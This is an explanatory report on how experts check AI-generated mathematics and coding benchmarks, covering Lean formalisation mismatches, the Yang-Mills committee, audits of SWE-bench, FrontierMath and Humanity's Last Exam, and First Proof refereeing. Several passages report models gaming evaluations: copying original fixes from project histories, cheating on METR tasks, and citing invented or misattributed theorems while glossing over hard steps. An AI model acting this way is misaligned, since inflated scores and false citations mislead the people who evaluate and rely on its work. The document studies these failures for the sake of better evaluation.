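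On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues published a comparison of OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. Their main example is Lemma 8.6, a technical result that the paper uses in the proof of its theorem.

The lemma concerns a function F on a square whose opposite edges join up (a torus). An operator N differentiates functions in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. Let ‖G‖ᵣ be the largest size that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper's bound is

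‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where C may depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of the result, one therefore needs to control m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest results that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Lean code lead instead to

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

This is weaker, because it requires control of one more derivative to reach the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs split F into waves with frequencies k, which are pairs of whole numbers. Undoing the differentiation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its wave at frequency k is at most about (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Multiplying these gives

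(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)⁻³.

The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite. The paper's exponents are therefore sufficient. The Lean proof makes the waves shrink with the fourth power of r instead of the third. This is faster than necessary and requires one more derivative.

This difference alone is little cause for concern, because F is smooth and so has the additional derivative, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem without the paper's sharper bound. But the Lean code does not appear to verify the paper's version of Lemma 8.6, which matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma.

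A second example involves a larger change. The paper uses an inequality about pressure to show that two solutions must be the same, and it bounds the pressure term by one measure of the difference between them. The Lean version's bound also uses a measure of how quickly that difference varies in space, and the argument for it is substantially different, so neither bound simply replaces the other.

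Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help find the discrepancies, and told it they suspected a mistranslation before asking it to look for one. A prompt like that could well produce false alarms. But they say they carefully checked both proofs by hand, and they print the relevant Lean code so other specialists can make the comparison themselves. Nobody has compared the whole paper with the code, so these two examples don't show how common such differences are.

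They also state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This explanation is reasonable, and in its code repository, OpenAI promises only formalisations of the paper's "results". But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked one, and people still have to check the other.

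### Whether a machine could guarantee a faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also have a theoretical argument that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. It builds on the problem of the missing least number. Suppose a textbook chooses a polynomial p from a list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in n and k other variables. It defines n* as the least n for which

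p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r has a meaning only if n* exists. If it does not, Bastounis and colleagues argue, a faithful translator should refuse, because any version that Lean accepts must have changed the meaning.

They prove that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether n* exists. This holds even if the algorithm can use a solution to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general. More complicated definitions of the same kind lead to even harder questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

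On this basis they say that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Their appendix defines this phrase more narrowly. A program can solve the halting problem (whether another program ever stops) "in the limit" by answering "never stops" and changing its answer if the other program stops. Its answer will eventually be right, but it may never be able to tell that the answer is final. Some harder problems need several such limits, one inside another. "Any computational problem" means any problem that can be solved with a finite number of these limits. "Faithful autoformalisation" means responding to every text with either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists.

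The second condition is very demanding. The theorem does not apply to a system that may answer "I cannot tell whether this number exists", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system would often have to give that answer. The system could also write the existence of n* into the Lean theorem as an explicit assumption, which readers could accept or question. This arguably departs from the textbook, but anyone can see the change.

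The theorem is also no reason to trust human translators more, since people have no general method for deciding these cases either. It does not prevent experts from comparing one paper with one body of code. The mistranslations found by hand are more useful than the theorem for deciding how far to trust a particular Lean proof, though they do not yet provide an error rate.

### The Yang-Mills committee

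Some formal statements are much easier to check than others. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem involves only whole numbers and powers, so a good student could confirm that the formal statement is right. A formal statement of the Yang-Mills problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, would be much harder to check. Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. Solving the problem means constructing the theory rigorously and showing that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). Anyone who wants to prove that the theory exists first has to define what would count as Yang-Mills theory.

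OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the existence part. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the announcement, which dates the written proof to 9 September and the completed Lean version to 16 October. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page written proof. It gave its material to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross, even though a group of mathematicians advising the company called for immediate release.

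Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem states the intended problem, so the committee concentrated on that. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said they were checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version agreed with the informal treatment. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. They also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports, so their endorsement covered only the formal theorem.

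On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang-Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. A computer could have accepted the original proof without revealing either problem.

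On the same day, the committee released all the remaining material, including the written proof. It marked each item as unassessed and explained that a group like theirs should not set the policy for delaying publication. By then, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a later post on the Columbia blog, other groups had already begun to work around the delay, using AI agents to write explanations from the Lean code within hours of its release. These explanations may be easier to read than the original, but an expert still has to check that they match the code.

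The blog disputes that OpenAI has solved the existence half of the prize problem, arguing that it has proved only "weak existence". This roughly means showing that a series of ever finer approximations has some limit without establishing enough about that limit. The blog quotes the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, as excluding weak existence. The blog is openly hostile to the project, but its objection is specific. Jaffe sits on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", Mint reports. Witten's praise is compatible with the blog's objection, since a theorem can construct something that deserves the name Yang-Mills theory and still fall short of the prize's conditions. Experts have to compare the formal theorem with those conditions to settle whether it meets them.

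Witten also thought the result was unlikely to change how physicists work, because they already trust the theory's predictions. He expected a proof of the mass gap to matter more, since it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons.

OpenAI's announcement also covered related theories, including quantum chromodynamics, which describes the strong nuclear force. After the November release, another post on the Columbia blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, described the available assessments of that additional material as highly incomplete. The committee's confidence in the pure Yang-Mills theorem should not carry over to those claims.

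### When there are hundreds of proofs

Five senior physicists spent about two weeks on one formal theorem before they endorsed it. Few results will get that much attention. In October 2026 OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them formalised in Lean. At two weeks each, one specialist would need about 28 years to read them all.

Formalisation leaves experts much less to check, because a reader who only wants to know whether a result is true can concentrate on the statement, its definitions and its axioms. This may take only a few minutes for a theorem about whole numbers, but a new definition in geometry may need a specialist who knows both the field and Mathlib. Counting the manuscripts that compile therefore does not show how many of the announced theorems somebody has confirmed. Experts still have to read and grade the proof itself when a manuscript has no Lean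 version, or when someone wants to rely on the written argument rather than just its conclusion.

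## Audits of code tests and expert-written answer keys

Even a Lean proof depends on someone having written the right formal statement, and most AI benchmarks use much looser automatic checks, which run an AI system's code against a set of tests or compare its final answer with an answer key. The tests and keys already contain the experts' judgement, and readers can't detect mistakes in them from the published scores. In 2025 and 2026, several groups rechecked well-known benchmarks of both kinds and found faults in a large share of the problems they examined.

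### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People report faults in a program as "issues". A developer submits a fix as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Each SWE-bench problem is an issue that developers resolved this way. An AI system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it has to write a patch, a change to the code that resolves the issue.

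A computer then runs two sets of tests that the system never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

The tests come from the original pull request. The developer wrote them to check her own fix and had no reason to allow for every other way of fixing the fault. Her tests may therefore reject good patches, or accept bad ones with mistakes she didn't think to test for.

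In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then widely used this set to report their models' progress.

### OpenAI's two audits

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems. The company picked the 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

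In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforced details of one solution. The tests for one problem, from a tool called pylint, import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name will fail before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, a developer of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in one pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

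The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose them because o3 had trouble with them, and a model is very likely to have trouble with a problem whose tests reject correct code. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the full set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true figure may well be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the others. Their tests probably reject less correct code, because o3 passed them consistently. But problems whose tests are too easy to pass would also have ended up among the 362, so the audit provides little evidence about how often bad code passes.

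A programmer who could solve every problem but not guess the hidden requirements would have scored at most 83.6%, so a best score of 80.9% left little room for improvement. Models can also pass a faulty test if they have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added it in a later version. OpenAI then showed that models from three developers, including OpenAI, could reproduce original fixes or exact details of problem descriptions. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

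OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision on their findings, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers formed a view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis, which made them somewhat less likely to simply agree with it. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so neither count includes any broken tasks among them.

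A commenter on the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* who had independently audited the full set estimated that 15–24% of its tasks are unsolvable. This is closer to OpenAI's estimates than it looks, because OpenAI's "broken" tasks include some whose tests are too lenient, which makes them too easy rather than unsolvable. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Without these tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%.

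If a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable, no system could score above about 75%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some tasks that the reviewers thought an honest solver would fail. Perhaps the reviewers were too harsh, or the models guessed what the hidden tests required. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' change histories, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

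### Maintainers review patches that passed

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied the opposite error, in which code passes the tests but a project's maintainers would reject it. In its 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it.

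The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

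Maintainers refused some patches over style or the project's conventions. They refused others for more serious reasons, because the patches did not fix the reported fault, or fixed it but broke other code, although every test had passed. METR thinks better instructions to the models might remove many of the style problems. It also points out that human developers usually get to revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, while the models had one attempt.

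The 68% baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 55% to 81%, so the model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers also reviewed old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have judged some patches by standards that their projects adopted later. Still, they rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that "fit to merge" depends a good deal on who is reviewing and when.

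METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests, but OpenAI found that many tests reject correct code. METR checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The studies also differed in that OpenAI looked specifically at the hardest problems and asked whether code worked rather than whether a maintainer would merge it. The same benchmark can therefore understate what models can do on some problems and overstate it on others, and the two errors do not cancel predictably.

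METR also found that scores based on maintainers' judgments improved about 10 points a year more slowly than scores based on tests, but it regards this as weak evidence. The difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time. The evidence is stronger for the gap between the two sets of scores, and METR says this gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers in its earlier productivity trial.

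### What a wrong answer key does to a score

The effect of a wrong key is easier to calculate. Suppose that a fraction e of the answers in a key are wrong, that a system gives the true answer to a fraction a of the questions whatever the key says, and that it matches a wrong key with probability m. Its expected score is

score = (1 − e)a + em.

When answers are long numbers or formulas, a system will rarely match a wrong key by luck, so m is close to 0. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a flawless solver (a = 1) therefore scores about 90%. A system that scores 95% on the same test must have matched at least half of the wrong keys. It may have seen the key in training, or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

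| True accuracy | Score if 10% of keys are wrong | Score if 29% of keys are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 63.9% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 71% |

Wrong answer keys have little effect on the scores of weak systems but matter much more for strong ones. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a system that gets 10% of questions right loses only about one percentage point. A system with a true accuracy of 95% makes half as many mistakes as one with 90%, but the same wrong keys raise their measured error rates to 14.5% and 19%, so it appears to make only about a quarter fewer. The better system still ranks higher, as long as neither matches the wrong keys more often than the other.

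### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote and reviewed for Epoch AI. A computer marks each answer against the key. The three lower tiers run from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is at research level. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check them. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The errors affected 42% of the original set.

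The problems were peer-reviewed before Epoch AI released them. According to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki, the reviewers worked blind, and a second review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers and six with missing assumptions. That is at most eight flawed problems, or 23%, a little over half the rate found later. Readers did not reliably catch errors either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a public sample problem that contained a nonsensical formula. Apparently nobody had reported the mistake before, and the problem's author confirmed it when someone did.

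Epoch AI's 42% counts every problem that it corrected or removed, but a problem with a missing assumption may still have had the answer that most solvers would reach. A flawless solver could therefore have scored more than 58% on the old version. Scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The formula predicts this if the errors hurt all the models about equally.

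Experts can also misjudge what a problem tests, even when their answer key is correct. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the problem's author had not known about the preprint. The model's answer was correct, but it was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the author had intended.

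### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 mostly doctorate-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors competed for prizes and that a question could go forward only if leading AI models failed it. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went on to human reviewers and received one to three reviews each.

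Screening for questions that models fail also selects for wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that no model ever matched one. All 3,500 would pass the screening and make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. A small error rate among contributors can therefore become a large one in the test, unless the reviewers catch the errors. That would have been hard for them to do. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

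The 29% comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. It used one of its agents and independent experts to check the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse had a stake in the result, since it had noticed the errors while testing its own agent on these questions, and wrong answer keys would have lowered that agent's score. It published a smaller set of questions that it had vetted, so others could see which ones it trusted.

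Scale AI responded by revising the paper and running its own check, which found an error rate of 18%, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post with comments on the forum LessWrong. At that rate, a flawless solver would score about 82%, compared with 71% at FutureHouse's rate. This difference is large enough to change how one reads a high score, but both checks found far more errors than a test for expert-level systems should have.

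Part of the gap may come from what each side counted as an error. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later recheck of the whole exam, separates faults in the question, the final answer and the worked solution. A question may lack the information needed to answer it, or a later theoretical result may have made it invalid. An answer key may give only part of the answer. A worked solution may contain a false step but still reach the correct answer, so the error doesn't affect any system's score. Auditors who count all of these faults will report a higher error rate than auditors who count only wrong final answers.

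### Human times and cheating

METR's time horizons also depend on expert judgement about how long tasks take. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. When METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

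If the time estimates for long tasks were twice what people actually need, a model that completes half of the tasks labelled "16 hours" would have a true horizon of eight hours, and the error would not be detectable from the model's results. If the estimates for short tasks were accurate, progress would also look faster than it is, because newer models complete more of the long tasks.

The criteria for completing a task can also be faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper quoted in comments on the LessWrong post about Humanity's Last Exam, lists several benchmarks that gave credit for no work. τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. SWE-Lancer did not fully separate the AI agents from the answers, so agents could score 100% without solving anything.

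METR's June 2026 horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. Neither choice is clearly right, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but might have been able to do it without cheating. With so few tasks of this length, reclassifying a few attempts could change the estimate a lot. The range is more informative than a single published horizon for such a model, which would mostly reflect METR's rule about cheating.

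### Why auditors could find these errors

The auditors could support their disagreements with the original experts with evidence, not just opinion. An engineer can show that a test imports a function that the issue never mentions, and anyone can confirm this by reading both. A chemist can point to a published measurement that contradicts the key. A mathematician can rework a problem and find the step that fails. Such evidence can persuade the person who made the mistake, as it did the person who wrote the nonsensical formula.

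Better AI systems also make these errors easier to find. When a strong model keeps failing a problem, reviewers have a reason to check it first, and OpenAI says that models can now inspect tests and code at a depth that was previously too costly. However, looking mainly at failures misses errors that raise models' scores. Once auditors have fixed a problem, they can also correct earlier results by scoring older models again on the new version, as Epoch AI did for a selection of models after it corrected FrontierMath.

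These auditing methods work less well when an expert has scored the usefulness of some advice or the promise of a research idea. If she is wrong, no failed program or published measurement will show it, and if a second expert disagrees, somebody still has to decide which of them to believe. The audits had this difficulty with the one-fifth of FutureHouse's questions that depended on interpretation, and with the merged patches that maintainers later refused.

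## Blind refereeing of written mathematical proofs

A proof written in ordinary mathematical language is either correct or not, but mathematicians have to read it to find out, because a computer cannot check it directly the way it can check code against tests or an answer against a key. An objection to a proof usually comes with evidence, such as a counterexample to one of its steps, so mathematicians can settle most objections once someone raises them. Finding the faulty step is harder and may take days in a long proof.

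The best evidence on how well referees judge AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which research mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not yet published. It ran three batches of ten problems in 2026 and made the grading stricter after the first batch.

### The informal first batch

First Proof, which anyone could enter, released its first problems on 5 February and the answers nine days later. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers had no funding or formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians discussed the solutions, and the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' own trials, AI models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, two of which were correct.

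OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. Based on expert feedback, the company first said that five of its ten solutions were likely to be correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then added problem 2 as a sixth and acknowledged that the company's method "leaves a lot to be desired" (The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes both statements). Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. There was no procedure for deciding who was right, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the mathematicians who worked with the model had helped it.

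Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto later estimated that the entries together had solved about eight of the problems but also contained "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he contrasts the models' errors with those of students, who are not trying to make them. A model may overstate a published result it cites, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

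### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited referees, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never been made public and that one expert had refereed. The contributors also tried their problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten problems that First Proof kept.

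The four AI systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have its work checked along the way. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built one harness, ProofCouncil, and teams from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton built the other two. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, which left 39 solutions to grade.

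Thirty mathematicians graded them, three for each problem, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three referees read each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. They saw the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave one of four grades:

- essentially flawless, if they had only stylistic objections;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that someone could readily correct;
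- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to fix;
- reject, if the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked where the boundaries between grades were. The editors told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field would repair the error. If the referee would trust that repair without reviewing it, the grade was minor revisions. Otherwise, it was major revisions. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The editors then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict, counting the top two grades as a pass.

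The animal names hid which system had written each solution, but the referees knew that all the authors were AI systems. They also graded no human proofs, so there is no baseline like the one METR obtained by showing maintainers patches that their own projects had merged. But they could compare each solution with a known human proof, which a journal referee usually can't do. A known proof helps a great deal because it shows the referee in advance where the difficult step is.

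### What the referees decided

The table gives the editors' verdicts, along with what the problems' authors wrote beforehand about the time they had needed.

| Problem | Human time | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Princeton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | About 4 years, on and off, for a closely related problem | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
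| 3. Discrete probability | Not stated | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | About 2 weeks at a third of working time | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
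| 8. Matroids | Not stated | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not stated | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks, estimated for a strong graduate student | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil solved six problems, UCLA and ChatGPT five each, and Princeton one (its team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run). Only five solutions were essentially flawless. If First Proof had required that grade, ProofCouncil's score would have fallen from six to two.

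The scores are therefore quite sensitive to where the threshold for minor revisions falls. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* calls this threshold "somewhat murky" and gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT "four to five". The rankings are also fragile. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, places UCLA ahead of ChatGPT, though both passed the same five problems and ChatGPT had one more flawless solution.

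Castelvecchi's headline is harder to justify because no human took the test. First Proof chose only problems that mathematicians had already solved and that the models in its preliminary tests had failed to solve. This was a sensible way to find new and difficult questions, but it guaranteed humans a perfect score. Nobody knows how many of the ten problems a mathematician from a neighbouring field would have solved in a day.

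How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to how well the systems would do on it. Two systems solved the lattice problem, which had taken two mathematicians four or five months, but none made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which had taken one mathematician about two weeks of part-time work. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. The clearest case is Problem 2, whose author, Richard Schwartz, had published a solution to a related problem. All three systems that passed had adapted his proof.

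Even in mathematics, the referees sometimes had to decide what counted as an answer. Problem 3 concerns a weighted sum of random variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, where the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. Nobody knows the full answer. The authors had proved that the property holds whenever p is at most 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed the connection their proof depends on, but it proved the property for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions. That seems fair, but a grader using an answer key that contained only the authors' result would have marked the solution wrong.

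### How often the referees differed

In their summaries of the reports, the editors say the referees made the same recommendation on at least 22 of the 39 solutions. The editors mention different recommendations on only two. For the rest, they often describe the objections without giving each referee's grade, so there may have been more small disagreements.

One of the two differences was minor. One referee recommended minor revisions to ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 and another called it essentially flawless, but both thought the mathematics was correct. The other difference was over problem 8, where the referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution or ask for major revisions. The solution relies on a claim that it presents as known, citing two works, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would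 take substantial work to prove, and they spent a good deal of time looking for a proof themselves. They agreed about the gap but disagreed about how hard it would be to fill.

This is a weakness of the four grades generally. Whether a proof has a gap is a question of fact, but a referee choosing between minor and major revisions, or between major revisions and rejection, is predicting how a repair would go. The prediction can be checked once somebody has attempted the repair, but First Proof's grades were final before that could happen.

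The referees also weren't fully independent when they reached this high level of agreement. They met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the editors told them to make their own judgements. Talking probably made the verdicts more accurate, since one referee could point out an error that the other had missed. But it also means we can't tell from the rate of agreement how often a referee working alone would miss an error.

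### Gaps at the difficult steps

The referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and then rushed through the hardest ones. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was mostly clear, but it spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works irrelevant to the claim. For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

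Other gaps were less obvious. In problem 5, ChatGPT cited a result as if it held at every point, but it holds only at almost every point (everywhere except on a negligible set). That distinction was the whole difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. In problem 3, both UCLA and ChatGPT relied on lemmas that do not seem to appear in the works they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. A slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would amount to an open conjecture.

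Referees could demonstrate some errors in a single line. Princeton's solution to problem 4 began with two inequalities about a pair of rectangular boxes in four dimensions. One referee pointed out that multiplying all the side lengths by c multiplies the left-hand sides by c⁴ and the right-hand sides by c⁵. An inequality of that form fails for some box sizes, because c can be made large enough or small enough to violate it.

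This pattern could easily mislead an examiner who has learned from students to trust a careful-looking proof. The specialists at Harvard knew which steps were hard and checked those. A reader who checked a random sample of lines would mostly have picked routine ones and found them correct.

The harnesses' own automatic checks missed many of these flaws. Abouzaid and colleagues found many faulty citations even though the harnesses had tried to verify them. ProofCouncil's failed solution to problem 4 made very clear that the result was unproved, and UCLA's failed solution to problem 5 had an acknowledged gap. On the four-grade scale, both received the same grade as ChatGPT's solution with the invented theorem.

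### The third batch

In October, First Proof introduced negative scores, so that a system scores higher by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a wrong proof (First Proof, 2026). Suppose, for example, that a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and a blank earns nothing. A system whose proof is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average by submitting it, so it should submit only if p is above one half. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered.

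For First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), thirty referees met for two days to grade five systems on ten new problems, whose human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This avoids a confusion in the June grades, where "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical error or a correct proof that failed to credit its sources.

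ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running without a harness, solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Every solution from Humanize, a harness built on the openly available model Kimi K3, contained major errors. The reviewers scored citations and exposition separately, and even the good solutions were uneven. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

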